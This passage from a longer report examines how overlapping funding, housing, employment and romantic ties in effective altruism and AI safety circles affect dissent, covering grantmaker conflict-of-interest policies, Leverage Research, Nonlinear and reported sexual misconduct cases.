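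Karnofsky became co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy, then left and was a visiting scholar at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, according to the Berkman Klein Center's *Holden Karnofsky*. In January 2025 he joined Anthropic, where his wife, Daniela Amodei, was president. Mathews and Goldman (2025), in *Anthropic hired president Daniela Amodei’s husband*, reported that the company had not announced the hire. Anthropic confirmed that he was working on its Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for managing the risks of increasingly powerful models, and that he reported to the chief science officer, Jared Kaplan. Before he took the job, Karnofsky had said that he regularly opened meetings by disclosing his wife's role, and that she had pledged 80% of her Anthropic shares to charity, though the pledge was not legally binding.

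Joe Carlsmith also moved from Open Philanthropy to Anthropic. He had led Open Philanthropy's research on how soon transformative AI might arrive and how dangerous it might be, and he left at the end of October 2025 to help design the character of Anthropic's Claude models. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, Carlsmith (2025) recalled that his team had wanted thoughtful readers who did not trust its staff or advisers to be able to follow its reasoning and point out mistakes. Publishing the reasoning helps these readers test an argument without showing them how the people involved are related.

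Anthropic filed to go public on 26 October 2026. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) lists Dario Amodei as chief executive and a director, and Daniela Amodei as president and chair of the board. They and the five other co-founders were to control a special share carrying 50.1% of the vote on most shareholder matters. A separate trust can elect most of the board. The shares began trading on 19 November, after an offering that raised $81.3 billion. The price briefly valued the company at more than $2 trillion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026).

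Some of this wealth may now flow back to Coefficient Giving, as Open Philanthropy is now called. Before the listing, Semafor's *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* described it as a favourite of Anthropic's executives and a likely main channel for new donations from people enriched by AI. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* called it currently the biggest of the organisations that could receive significant money from Anthropic. If those donations arrive, a researcher who criticises Anthropic may be asking for money from an organisation whose donors own Anthropic shares and whose staff have former colleagues there. She would have reason to be cautious even if nobody at Coefficient Giving ever held the criticism against her.

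### Why Open Philanthropy stopped publishing personal ties

In August 2017, five months after announcing the OpenAI grant, Open Philanthropy generally stopped publishing relationship disclosures. It also removed most of the old ones from its website. Its *Relationship Disclosure Policy* says that the organization's thinking had changed about what information was important to share, and that some disclosures seemed to intrude needlessly on the privacy of staff and grantees. Open Philanthropy kept a few that people had already discussed in public or that readers needed to understand the basic case for a grant. The OpenAI disclosure is still on the grant page.

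Open Philanthropy staff who investigated grants still had to report potentially relevant relationships internally, and the people approving the grant had to consider those relationships. Open Philanthropy did not want to rule out grants involving such relationships, because it believed it would miss some of its best opportunities. Its investigators often had deep experience in a field and so knew the people in it.

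The privacy argument is serious, because a grantee may not want every future employer to know whom she lived with in 2017. But a private reporting system depends on how well the recipients handle the reports, which outsiders cannot check. The policy also does not specify what happens when the executive director has the tie.

### The Long-Term Future Fund's thresholds

The Long-Term Future Fund chose a more public approach. Its members worked part-time, and it relied on donors who could not question them in private. Oliver Habryka worked on a draft conflict-of-interest policy with the fund's other members and staff of the Centre for Effective Altruism, then posted it on the EA Forum for criticism. Habryka (2020) explained in *Request for Feedback* that the fund expected to make many of its grants to people its members already knew, so it would require recusal (withdrawal from the vote) in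 only a few cases and would publish more to compensate.

| Fund member's tie to the applicant | What the draft required |
|---|---|
| Current romantic or sexual partner, or one until less than a year ago | Recusal |
| Close family | Recusal |
| Substantial romantic or sexual relationship that ended over a year ago | Publication if the member stays in the decision and the fund makes the grant |
| Metamour (the partner of one's partner) | The same |
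| Housemate | The same |
| Very close friend or partner works for the applicant or depends on the applicant for money | The same |
| Close friend, seen about four hours a month over the past year, alone or in a small group | Disclosure, no recusal |
| Joint project with at least $10,000 at stake or more than 50 hours of work | Disclosure, no recusal |
| Ordinary friend | Nothing |

A past relationship counted as substantial if it had lasted more than two weeks or more than three dates. The draft also listed non-binding reasons to disclose, including a large imbalance of power, a history of conflict, a major favour, or an intense shared experience such as a silent meditation retreat.

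The draft distinguished between telling the other fund members and telling the public, but it did not specify which applied to close friends. Because the fund did not generally publish recusals, the public could learn less about the strongest ties than about weaker ones. For example, a donor might learn that a fund member had voted on a housemate's grant, but not that another member had recused herself because the applicant was her partner.

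### The argument over recusal

The first critic thought the draft was too lax and wanted recusal for close friendships and active collaborations. Another could not imagine judging a housemate, a close friend or a partner's boss objectively, especially if the applicant badly needed the money. One defender replied that successful chief executives often work, and sometimes live, with people they later have to fire, and that many of them make those decisions well.

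Habryka's main argument was that, for most grants, only one or two members of the fund knew enough about the project and the people to judge it, and those members were also the most likely to have ties to the applicants. He wrote that the whole fund could spend no more than about an hour on each grant. If the informed member withdrew, the others would either turn down a good project or take that member's word for it. If they took the member's word, their votes would look independent but would mostly reflect trust in a colleague with a conflict of interest.

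Several critics thought this problem was easy to solve. They said the recused member could describe the project and leave the vote to the others, who would have to investigate more carefully. Habryka replied that, in his experience, people who recused themselves stopped arguing for a grant, and it then usually failed. When a grant's strongest supporters had weak conflicts, he sought more references but still counted their votes. Another commenter thought a policy that let people with large conflicts effectively make the decision had achieved nothing, and wanted other members to research the application, partly to avoid favouring people already in the community.

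In an invented example, a fund member knows ten applicants, four with good projects and six with bad ones. The member would approve all four good projects and three of the bad ones, while less informed colleagues would approve two good ones and one bad one. The member approves two more of each, so the disagreement is about whether a good grant gains more than a bad one loses. Habryka and a supporter both invoked Open Philanthropy's idea of hits-based giving, which is that a few great successes can make up for many failures. On that view, the informed friend should usually vote.

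But the calculation leaves out applicants who know nobody on the fund. It also leaves out how people respond if friendship with a grantmaker appears to help win grants. Applicants who believe it does may be slow to criticise a fund member in public, even if they are wrong. Habryka worried about the opposite incentive, that recusal would penalise projects for working with grantmakers and grantmakers for getting to know projects they admired.

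One commenter objected to making past relationships public, because applicants might stay away or feel pressured into revealing their private lives. Others suggested an outside board, or letting applicants ask for a particular member to be recused so that nothing had to be published. Habryka doubted that an outside board would help, since its members would have even less time, and he feared weeks of delay. He was open to recusal requests, since grantees would see the write-up before publication and could ask for a new vote without that member. Another commenter described the Australian public service, where officials report possible conflicts to a senior manager, who decides what to do and keeps a confidential record. That would protect privacy and leave a record to inspect if anyone complained later.

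Some readers thought that words such as "metamour" and the references to drugs would scare off donors. Habryka replied that vague policies had failed in practice. He recalled that more than half of the clearest conflicts he had seen lead to abuses of power, in effective altruism and elsewhere, came from romantic relationships that such policies did not address. He offered the details only in private.

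### Later rules for funders and moderators

*COI policies for grantmakers*, a guide written in July 2023, noted that a grantmaker's whole social circle may see her as someone who can give money to them and their friends, a problem that ordinary workplace rules ignore. The guide recommended that grantmakers disclose friends and housemates without recusing themselves. It also suggested that a conflicted grantmaker could share information but not vote, which is close to what Habryka's critics had wanted. It said grantmakers should not ask out or date people they had funded, at least until some time had passed and their roles had changed. If a serious conflict arose, the programme should tell the grantee that someone else would decide on any future application, so that people would not start or stay in a relationship because of its effect on their funding.

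Under Coefficient Giving's *Conflict of Interest Policy*, each grant investigator keeps a list of relevant ties and updates it at least once a year. The list covers family, romantic partners, close friends, former employers, mentors, sources of financial support and anything else that might cause a conflict. The legal team then consults leadership and recommends a remedy, such as telling the other approvers, bringing in an independent reviewer or having the investigator withdraw. The choice depends partly on how intense the conflict is and whether another suitable reviewer is available. The public summary sets no numerical thresholds for relationships and does not mention housemates.

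Open Philanthropy's 2025 version, from before the change of name, gave more examples of conflicts, including a staff member who investigated a grant to a friend or romantic partner, or who supervised the investigator. The current summary omits that example, though its general definition probably still covers the case. A new section discourages staff from joining non-profit boards, especially those of grantees, and suggests attending as an observer instead.

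The EA Forum's moderators also face conflicts of interest, though they handle posts rather than money. On 25 July 2025 they adopted a written policy, which the head moderator, Sarah, posted on the Forum. The policy acknowledges that moderators will often know someone involved in a case because the community is so closely connected. The larger a moderator's conflict, the stronger the reason to put another moderator in charge, though the first may still give an opinion. When a case involves a moderator's partner or employer, the moderator should avoid even appearing to influence the result.

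The Centre for Effective Altruism pays for the moderation, so its employees cannot easily avoid every case about the Centre. Under the policy, they should prefer a moderator from outside the organisation and lean against moderating criticism of it. Sarah, who worked there, acknowledged having the power to veto any decision even after promising to defer to others.

### The 2017 grant under each set of rules

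If these rules had applied to the OpenAI grant, they would have led to different results, in several places depending on how someone interpreted them.

| Rules | Housemates at OpenAI | Fiancée's brother at OpenAI | What the public would learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy, from August 2017 | Internal disclosure | Internal disclosure | Nothing by default |
| Habryka's draft, 2020 | Publication, or voluntary recusal | Recusal if he counts as close family | The ties, if Karnofsky stayed in the decision |
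| Coefficient Giving, current | Internal disclosure if they are close friends or pose another conflict | Internal disclosure, then a remedy chosen case by case | No promise of publication |

Habryka's draft applied to ties with a "potential grantee", which could mean OpenAI as an organisation or the people who worked there. If it meant only the organisation, the housemate rule would not have applied to Karnofsky just because he lived with two OpenAI researchers, though the rule about very close friends employed by a grantee might still have required publication. The draft also did not say whether a fiancée's brother counted as close family. If he did, Karnofsky would have had to withdraw from the vote, and donors might never have learned why.

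The two advisers, Amodei and Christiano, had the most direct conflict because OpenAI employed them, but these policies mainly concern people who investigate or vote on grants. Coefficient Giving's policy covers "team members", and its public summary does not specify whether that includes outside advisers. The 2023 guide suggested extending such rules to people whom grantmakers regularly consult about applicants. The Forum's rule about employers, applied by analogy, would have kept both advisers out of any assessment of OpenAI.

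The board seat is the part of the 2017 grant that conflicts most with Coefficient Giving's current policy. Open Philanthropy made placing its director on the grantee's board central to the grant. The policy now generally discourages such placements, though Coefficient Giving could still make an exception. A commenter on the 2023 guide argued that funders outside effective altruism often take board seats to keep some control over how a grantee spends their money. On that view, Karnofsky's seat was a sensible condition of the grant, and the concern was who judged whether the grant was worth making.

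### What the rules can do for a grantee who disagrees

Most of these rules are meant to stop funders from being too generous to friends. A grantee who publicly contradicts a funder worries instead that someone will be too hard on her. Habryka's draft listed a history of conflict, even online, as a reason to disclose, but made disclosure on that ground optional. The 2023 guide also mentioned people with whom a grantmaker had argued a lot on the internet. Coefficient Giving's list could include a personal feud under "any other interests", if the investigator recognised it as a conflict and wrote it down.

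The public might still never learn of a conflict of interest behind a rejection, because the Long-Term Future Fund did not publish rejections and Habryka planned to write no conflict statements for them. He acknowledged that this left a significant number of decisions without accountability. For example, a fund member might dislike an applicant's post attacking short AI timelines and vote against her project. If the other members agreed, donors would see neither the rejection nor the conflict. A statement might appear if they overruled the member and made the grant, but then the grudge would not have harmed her.

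Recusal would help her more if it also stopped the offended member from advising the others. When only one or two people at a fund understand a project, the rest will be tempted to ask them about it. An independent reviewer from another city might be safer. Naming that reviewer before she publishes her criticism would also help, because she would know as she wrote that the member she might offend would not judge her next application.

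Under the rule that someone else decides future applications, a grantee who breaks up with a grantmaker, or moves out of a shared house, need not fear that the same person will decide her next grant. The rule weakens the kind of link between two roles that, in the earlier worked example, turns one quarrel into several losses. It does not create another funder, though. If every reviewer at the largest funder of AI risk work believes that AI may soon kill everyone, changing reviewers will do little for an applicant who wants to argue that it won't. As with hiring, the funder may also have an ordinary reason to refuse her.

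The Forum's moderators lean against acting on posts that criticise the organisation that pays for their work, which is the closest anyone here comes to protecting dissent directly. No funder's policy described here includes a similar protection, such as a presumption that public criticism should not count against an application, or an appeal for applicants who believe it did.

Conflict-of-interest policies also don't restrict a donor's own preferences. In May 2025, Habryka, by then at Lightcone Infrastructure, criticised Open Philanthropy on a podcast. According to TimothyTelleenLawton (2025), in *Oliver Habryka on OpenPhil and GoodVentures*, he believed that concern for the reputation of its main funder, Dustin Moskovitz's foundation Good Ventures, had stifled Open Philanthropy. When Good Ventures dropped a handful of causes, Open Philanthropy had apologised to the affected grantees for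 the surprise but said it was still deeply aligned with the foundation. If Habryka was right, a grantee could lose funding over an embarrassing opinion even if she had no personal tie to anyone who handled her application, and the legal team would find no conflict of interest.

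## Shared houses and live-in employment

Grantmakers' conflict-of-interest policies do not cover shared houses, where the person who collects the rent may also be a resident's friend or colleague. Residents make their own rules about who moves in, who runs the house and what to do after a quarrel. At two organisations in these networks, Leverage Research and Nonlinear, staff lived with the people who paid or directed them.

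### How a group house works

Group houses are common in the Bay Area largely because rents are high and the region has many old mansions with big common rooms and plenty of bedrooms. *Better Living Through Group Chemistry* (2024), by the journalists Santi Ruiz and Lydia You, draws on interviews with more than a dozen residents and leaders of such houses. It covers shared living in general rather than rationalists, but rationalists rent in the same market. In 2016, residents of one San Francisco house paid between $950 and $1,450 a month and slept on mattresses on the floor. Twelve people can also buy groceries more cheaply together.

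Often a few residents sign the lease and collect rent from the others. In a San Francisco house that TIME described in 2023, a man and a woman signed the lease, managed the rent and arranged for people to move in and out. Unlike an ordinary landlord, who rarely knows what tenants think, a leaseholder who lives in the house hears their opinions at dinner. Phil Levin, who co-founded several group houses, told Ruiz and You, "No one wants to be a part of their landlord's community". He was explaining why companies had struggled to make a business of shared living, but someone whose housemate holds the lease is in much the same position.

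In some houses, a newcomer sublets a room for up to a few months before the residents vote on whether to offer her a permanent place. This trial is a sensible way to avoid a bad match, but it also gives her a reason to avoid arguments with the people who will decide whether she can stay. Haight St. Commons, a collective of more than two dozen communities in San Francisco, Berkeley and Oakland, has a single application form for all its houses.

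Houses also host events where people meet employers and investors. AGI House, a Silicon Valley house for people building AI companies, holds weekly hackathons that have attracted the Google co-founder Sergey Brin. The researcher Toby Shorin told Ruiz and You that group houses are key to forming the social capital that San Francisco depends on. The house on Delano Avenue played a similar role for OpenAI, without any formal programme.

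Residents also describe benefits unrelated to their careers. One organiser said that many of them had been lonely before they came to San Francisco. Winter Ku, a founder of a house with six adults and three children, helps pay the rent of housemates with less money. The household spends a lot of time resolving conflicts, and Ku thinks the commitment to doing so helps bind people together. Gluckman thought much the same about Barotse villages. But Ku also said that the house left little time or energy for other parts of life. A resident in that position may have few outside friends to call on if her housemates turn against her.

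Most people who leave a group house probably do so on good terms, because they want more space or are starting a family. Thomas Schulz, who founded a group of shared apartments for people starting AI companies, had moved to an ordinary flat-share by age 27 because he no longer enjoyed living with 30 people. But a resident who falls out with the others has to find a room at market rent, perhaps quickly, and may lose invitations to events where she would have heard about jobs. If her housemates are also her colleagues, she still has to see them at work.

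Ruiz and You found that the founders of these houses tend to believe that meeting the wrong person does little harm, while meeting the right one could be worth almost anything. That is reasonable for a party, but the harm is greater if the wrong person holds the lease.

### An accusation in a San Francisco house

As part of an investigation of sexual misconduct in effective altruism, TIME described a Victorian house whose residents included AI researchers, rationalists and company founders. About a third of the residents were effective altruists, and the house regularly hosted effective altruist events, but it had no formal connection with the movement.

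In late 2021, an ex-girlfriend of the male co-leader accused him of sexual misconduct and told the female co-leader. The female co-leader said that he had once climbed into her bed without her consent. She told other residents about the ex-girlfriend's accusation and recommended that he step down. The residents then turned against her, according to both women.

The man denied both women's allegations. He said that his ex-girlfriend had never accused him of misconduct during their four-year relationship and first did so months after a messy breakup. He also said that he and the female co-leader had "cuddled a lot", and accused her of using the allegations to keep control of the house. Both women said they had gone to the police, who confirmed receiving two reports but would not describe any action they had taken.

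The residents discussed what to do in a shared online document. One wondered how to live with someone who had perhaps an X% chance of having done something horrible. Another replied that between 1% and 10% of people had committed sexual assault, depending on the definition, so the chance of living with at least one such person was between 27% and 96%. Those figures fit a house with about 31 other residents, since 1 − 0.99³¹ is 27% and 1 − 0.9³¹ is 96%.

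The calculation correctly gave the chance that somebody in the house had committed assault, but the residents had to decide about one man whom two women had complained about. They could have started with the same 1% to 10% and adjusted it for the complaints. With a starting figure of 5%, the probability rises to 51% if complaints like these are 20 times as likely when they are true as when they are false, and to 21% if they are only five times as likely. The man's account of a bitter breakup and a struggle over the house was in effect an argument for the lower ratio, and general statistics could not show whether he was right.

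One resident suggested a mediator, who held two or three sessions by video. Both women recalled that the mediator cast doubt on them, and the female co-leader said the mediator dwelt on the danger to the man's career and told them never to go to the police. The mediator told TIME that these accounts misrepresented what happened, and that involving the police can be unhelpful and retraumatising. Because other residents had said the woman was using the allegations to seize power, the mediator recommended that both leaders step down, but only the man resigned.

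He resigned, which is evidence against a simple story in which the house protected him and punished her. She kept her position, though by her account she suffered greatly for it. The complaint was difficult partly because she ran the house with him, so his departure would leave her in sole charge. Housemates who distrusted her could point to that gain, whether or not it was her motive. In a company, an employee can usually take a complaint to someone who does not share the accused person's job or live with him. Because this case concerned a report of misconduct, it is weak evidence of how the same residents would have treated a housemate who thought AI was harmless.

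### Leverage Research

Geoff Anders, a philosopher, intended Leverage Research's work on psychology as a first step towards improving the world. The staff lived and worked in a New York brownstone, then in a house in Oakland, and then in a four-storey apartment building near Lake Merritt. According to *Common knowledge about Leverage Research 1.0*, an anonymous September 2021 post by a friend of several members, perhaps half the members lived in the building. Living there was optional, but Leverage particularly encouraged new members to do so.

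The fullest history is *The Inside Story Of Leverage Research 1.0* (2026) by the journalist Lydia Laurenson, who interviewed Anders and many former staff. She hired professional fact-checkers, but she is a close friend of one of her main sources, the physicist James Dama. In a hostile review, *Crying Through the Walls*, Morris pointed out that she had accepted a $35,000 grant from a fund backed by Jaan Tallinn, an early funder of Leverage. Morris also called her article propaganda, which is hard to reconcile with how much of it is unflattering, but Morris was right about the conflict of interest.

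Many early members enjoyed living there. They put on plays, sang sea shanties and went to a diner at two in the morning. Researchers could work on almost anything they could justify. Emily Crotteau, who joined in 2015 and deferred a biology doctorate, told Laurenson that the early years were "very, very idyllic". Members shared a building with their employer but still disagreed openly about politics. Leverage employed several neoreactionaries, members of an online right-wing movement, alongside feminists who strongly opposed them.

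People sometimes moved into the building before they worked for Leverage. Tyler Alterman did so in 2014 while working for the Centre for Effective Altruism, and later switched to Leverage. Dama moved across the country in 2017 to join Leverage's new startup incubator, which soon fell apart. By then he had given up on an academic career and was living in his employer's building, so leaving would have been hard even without threats. He began working full-time in Leverage's psychology programme instead, expecting this to be temporary.

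The psychology programme was the most unusual part of the arrangement. Anders had developed a technique called charting, in which a trainer helped someone map their beliefs and goals and find the cause of a problem. *Common knowledge about Leverage Research 1.0* describes trainers as part manager and part therapist, assessing members' work and hearing about their private lives. Few trainers had professional training in psychology. Leverage replied that charting had always been voluntary and that some staff had never done it. One former employee agreed that nobody had to train with a manager, but other people who knew the organisation said that individual trainers strongly expected it.

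Zoe Curzi, a former researcher at Leverage, published a long essay, *My Experience with Leverage Research*, in October 2021. She described trainers doing intimate psychological work with people they also lived with, funded or befriended. Colleagues came to believe that they could harm each other's minds, and she wrote that she had feared "mental invasion" by them and had suffered from the effects long after she left. A therapist normally has no other role in a client's life, so that the client can speak freely and can stop going. At Leverage, by Curzi's account, someone who wanted to stop seeing a trainer might still have to work and live with that person.

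Curzi also wrote that Leverage had asked people who left to sign an unofficial agreement not to speak badly of it. Leverage later published the text of an agreement from 2019, when the original organisation broke up, and said it had intended people to enforce it socially rather than in court. For someone whose friends were nearly all former colleagues, social enforcement could be stronger than legal enforcement, because those friends could drop her without proving anything to a judge. Until 2016, Leverage also required staff to get permission to publish long pieces online. It then relaxed the rule for writing unrelated to work, and said it had approved most requests. One former employee recalled discussing the research freely with two partners and a counsellor outside the organisation.

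In the LessWrong discussion *Zoe Curzi's Experience with Leverage Research* (2021), a man who had visited Leverage for a couple of months in 2014 confirmed much of Curzi's account, though he had not come across the agreement or the talk of demons she described. He said he had written a critical post in 2018 and kept it anonymous to avoid "adverse consequences from friends who got more involved than me". When he began commenting openly, he promptly received an email telling him that Anders had already guessed he was the author.

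A former Leverage employee who thought the criticism inaccurate also asked to remain anonymous, fearing a backlash for saying anything positive. Another commenter had seen people from Leverage ostracised at parties in neighbouring communities. A member who left Leverage could therefore lose her friends there and still have other rationalists hold her past against her.

The most substantial defence of Leverage came from Cathleen, its former head of operations, in her December 2021 essay *In Defense of Attempting Hard Things*. She had enormous practical responsibilities there and believed in the work. She described a serious attempt at unorthodox research, and thought outsiders had dismissed the results without finding out what they were. Her essay also contains perhaps the clearest description of what members had at stake. She wrote that Leverage's breakup in 2019 was very bad for people who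 had relied on it for their friends, income, romantic prospects, reputations and hopes of improving the world. In the years that followed, only one other person from the group contacted her just to see how she was.

The closure of an organisation can cause these losses even when nobody dissents, breaking every tie at once as the quarrel did in the earlier worked example. Larissa Hesketh-Rowe, a former head of the Centre for Effective Altruism who had joined Leverage, gave Leverage's official explanation of the closure in November 2019. She wrote that the teams had developed separate cultures and plans, and that many staff did not want the central management that leaders had come to see as necessary. She apologised for an adversarial attitude towards other organisations and for some of Leverage's dealings with individuals. Her explanation came two years before Curzi's essay and did not address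 its claims.

Leverage responded to Curzi directly in 2021. Anders expressed sympathy, offered to reimburse staff for therapy and arranged intermediaries for people who did not want to contact Leverage themselves. He also said the organisation would publicly dissociate itself from the rationalist community. Leverage's own inquiry reported in April 2022 that three to five of about 45 people had had extremely negative experiences. It put much of the blame on how Leverage had organised the project.

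Three to five out of 45 is 7% to 11%. The worked example predicted a similar pattern, in which overlap leaves most people unharmed and a few very badly off. The count is uncertain because some people with largely negative experiences would not speak to the investigators. AI was only one of Leverage's many causes, and these complaints were about psychological methods, secrecy and power. They are evidence about what people lose by leaving an employer who is also their landlord, but very weak evidence about what they lose by contradicting anyone's view of AI.

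According to *Common knowledge about Leverage Research 1.0*, members told each other that theirs was the only group with a workable plan for saving the world. Former members disagreed about how common this belief was. Anyone who held it would see resigning as giving up on the world as well as on a job, and the same pressure could apply at AI organisations. The paper's anonymous author worried that people who think only a few projects matter will tolerate bad management in them.

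### Nonlinear

Kat Woods and Emerson Spartz founded Nonlinear to incubate AI safety projects. They moved from country to country, and two staff members travelled and lived with them for part of 2021 and 2022. Nonlinear was not based in the Bay Area, but the dispute that followed took place largely on LessWrong and the EA Forum, and the man who investigated it worked in Berkeley.

In September 2023 Ben Pace, who worked at Lightcone Infrastructure, published *Sharing Information About Nonlinear*. It drew on interviews with the two former staff, whom he called Alice and Chloe, and with other people who had known the founders. Pace acknowledged that he had searched for negative information and not tried to give a balanced picture. He reported that both women had felt isolated and financially dependent, and feared retaliation for speaking. He paid them $5,000 each.

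Woods replied for Nonlinear in December 2023 with *Nonlinear's Evidence*, a long rebuttal with screenshots of messages. She called many of the claims false or misleading, and objected that Pace had refused to wait a week for the founders to gather evidence. Pace thought he had given them enough chance to respond and had promised his sources a publication date. Spartz had threatened to sue for libel before Pace published.

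| Subject | What both sides accept | What they dispute |
|---|---|---|
| Home | The two women lived and travelled with the founders, and Nonlinear covered housing, food and travel | How free they were to live separately |
| Pay | Chloe received $1,000 a month in cash on top of her living costs | Whether the founders had led her to expect more |
| Alice's position | She worked on projects with the founders while living with them | When she became an employee, and how much control she would have over a project she was starting |
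| Friends and family | The women spent much of their time with the founders | Whether the founders discouraged outside contact |
| Publication | The founders asked for another week, and Pace published without waiting | Whether their evidence would have changed his report substantially |

The women told Pace that the founders had advised them not to spend time with people the founders considered low value, including family. The founders denied isolating anyone. They said that they had encouraged visits and calls home, and that Chloe's boyfriend had joined them for part of the trip. Both accounts could be partly true, because an employee can have her boyfriend visit for weeks and still depend on her employers for nearly everything after he leaves.

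The pay matters more here because its basic terms are undisputed. Nonlinear valued Chloe's package at about $70,000 a year, including $12,000 in cash. After six months on those terms, an employee would have received pay and benefits worth about $35,000 but could have saved at most $6,000. She would also lose her room and meals on the day she resigned, possibly in a country where she knew nobody else. The founders could fairly reply that an employee with no living costs can save all her cash pay, which many people on larger salaries in San Francisco cannot do. Even so, $6,000 would not last long in the Bay Area after she paid for a flight and a deposit.

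Both women left within a year of joining. The difficulty of leaving may have delayed them but did not keep them there. Their public criticism appeared more than a year after they had gone, under pseudonyms. By then they had the support of Pace and of Lightcone, which runs the forum where he published. Coleman's idea of closure helps to explain both the fear and the support. In a network where everyone hears the same news, a former employer and a former employee can each damage the other's prospects with a few messages, and each side accused the other of having done so.

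The founders, the two women and Pace all belonged to a network concerned with reducing the danger from AI, but none of the main complaints in the Nonlinear dispute was about AI timelines or the chance of catastrophe. Neither side claimed that people were suppressing doubts about AI risk, so the dispute is a poor example of that.

### Why some live-in groups go wrong

In *Why Are There So Many Rationalist Cults?*, a 2025 essay for the magazine *Asterisk*, the rationalist writer Ozy Brennan tried to explain what such groups have in common. Brennan interviewed people who had belonged to or known several troubled groups, including Leverage. The essay does not cover ordinary group houses, and most of the groups in it were small.

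Brennan explains this partly by what newcomers hope for. Yudkowsky's Sequences encourage readers to think that they can learn to reason far better than other people and so help save the world. Many who come to the Bay Area with that hope find an ordinary social scene and a shortage of jobs in AI safety. A confident leader's offer of a place in a small group with a grand plan is then very appealing. This fits some people who joined Leverage. Dama had lost faith in academia, and Crotteau wanted to work on root causes and worried that a doctorate would confine her to one field.

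Brennan also blames isolation and the way groups spend their time. Members who live together and talk mostly to each other have few chances to hear that an idea is strange. If they spend many hours a day discussing one another's psychology, they can come to believe almost anything, because there is no failed experiment or lost customer to show them they are wrong. Leverage published little of its psychological research while the programme was running, so outsiders had little chance to correct it. On this argument, overlapping ties are dangerous both because they make it hard to leave and because they cut people off from information.

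The belief that AI may soon kill everyone is also part of the explanation. Someone who thinks the stakes are that high may accept long hours, bad treatment or bizarre methods that they would refuse in another job. But thousands of people hold this belief and live normally, so it cannot be enough on its own. It also does not distinguish well between the groups, since AI was one of many concerns at Leverage.

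Brennan's essay supports only limited conclusions about housing because it looks for what groups that went wrong had in common, without comparing them with similar groups that did not go wrong. Ruiz and You mention a spreadsheet that tracks 50 shared houses in the Bay Area, and most such houses never attract a journalist. Suppose that 40 of the 50 were close-knit, and that the only two houses that ended in serious harm were among those 40. Every harmful house would then have been close-knit, even though 95% of close-knit houses avoided serious harm. To find out how much employment adds to the risk, a researcher would need to follow houses from the start and record which ones also employed their residents.

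Brennan advises rationalists to keep several unrelated groups of friends and to be wary of any group that provides their work, home and social life at once. The worked example's comparison of one person with four supports this advice, even without good figures on how often things go wrong. The advice is easier to follow for someone who already has savings and friends in the city. A newcomer on a small stipend may only be able to afford a room in a house with her colleagues.

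## Dating, misconduct complaints and careers

People who share houses and offices also date each other, and a partner can end up with influence over a woman's career without either of them planning it. People in effective altruism change jobs often, so a man she met at a party may be judging grants in her field two years later. If he mistreats her, complaining puts both the relationship and her next grant at risk.

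This can happen even if he does not retaliate, because his friends and other partners may believe him. Suppose ten people make most of the decisions about jobs and grants in her specialty, and she accuses one of them. If he has one partner among the other nine, two of the ten have a personal reason to doubt her. If he has three partners and a housemate among the nine, five of the ten do. Conflict-of-interest rules would miss most of these people. Even Habryka's detailed draft for the Long-Term Future Fund had no specific rule for an applicant who had accused a fund member's partner of assault.

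If the accusation is false, the accused man may wrongly lose his job, his home and several relationships. The people around him therefore have a reason to want evidence out of fairness, as well as self-interest.

### Two investigations in early 2023

In February 2023, TIME published an investigation of sexual misconduct in effective altruism. Its reporter interviewed more than 30 current and former effective altruists and people who lived among them. Seven women alleged misconduct ranging from harassment and coercion to sexual assault, much of it in the Bay Area. TIME checked their accounts against messages and documents from the time, and with other people involved and people the women had told soon afterwards.

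A month later the journalist Ellen Huet covered the wider rationalist and AI safety scene for Bloomberg Businessweek in *Silicon Valley's OBSESSION with the AI APOCALYPSE* (2023). Five of the eight women she spoke to alleged assault or misconduct. The AI researcher Sonia Joseph appears in both articles, so the two groups overlap and their counts of seven and five cannot be added to make twelve accusers. Because both reporters sought out people with something to report, their work is good evidence that such incidents happened and of how people responded, but not of how often they happened.

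Keerthana Gopalakrishnan, who moved to San Francisco after discovering effective altruism as a student in India, told TIME that men at informal gatherings had tried three times in a year to persuade her to join their polyamorous groups. She said they shamed or pressured her when she declined. In November 2022, after an incident of sexual harassment that she chose not to describe, she wrote on the EA Forum that the culture was hostile to women and that men controlled most of the funding and opportunities. One commenter called the post bigoted against polyamorous people. She took it down. The Centre for Effective Altruism's community health team later said it had seen quite a few supportive replies and had offered her help.

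### Evidence of retaliation

Many of the women would speak to TIME only anonymously. They feared personal or professional reprisals, because a small number of people and organisations controlled the most desirable jobs. Fear of losing her career may keep a woman from ever complaining, though it does not show that anyone would have punished her.

The most concrete report of career damage comes from an anonymous woman in Huet's article. She said that a prominent AI researcher had sexually abused her, and that after she confronted him, employers withdrew job offers and organisers cancelled her talks. An outsider cannot check whether the employers and organisers were reacting to her complaint, to something he had said about her, or to something unrelated. Several reversals after one confrontation would be an unlikely coincidence, but this is one person's account of other people's motives.

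Another woman accused a man of sexual coercion. The mediator, who had also handled the case in the San Francisco house, was dating him at the time. She recommended that he see a coach about consent, with no further consequences. The woman told TIME that friends soon began to cut her off in similarly worded messages, "as if there was a template". The similar wording suggests that the friends had talked to each other, though they might also have written much the same thing because they had all heard the same version of events. This is the case in the earlier worked example where separate people stop acting independently and a complainant loses several of them together.

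The mediator replied that she had been involved with the man before, during and after his relationship with the accuser, and that she had not considered her role an official mediation. She said she believed all the women and denied defending the men, but admitted that she had handled none of these situations perfectly. Even a scrupulous mediator with that history could not have reassured the accuser, who had no way to tell whether the advice was based on experience or on affection for the man.

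Joseph is one of the few accusers who spoke under her own name. In 2018, when she was 22 and starting out in AI research, someone introduced her to a prominent man in the field who was nearly twice her age. Over dinner, she said, he defended sexual relationships between older men and very young women as a good way to transfer knowledge, and she felt he was grooming her. Her roommate confirmed to TIME that Joseph had told her about it. TIME did not name the man or print a reply from him. The community health team said it was not certain who he was, but that one of the accounts resembled an earlier public accusation against a man. It said the Centre had banned that man from its events almost five years before, and that he had since become a critic of effective altruism.

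Joseph said the movement's treatment of women was part of the reason she distanced herself from it, and she later moved to Canada. After the article appeared, she also blamed the Bay Area's hacker houses, where a lot of professional networking takes place and there is no HR department or parent institution to complain to. She could leave the social scene over how men in it behaved without changing her mind about the danger of AI.

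### CFAR's dispute panel

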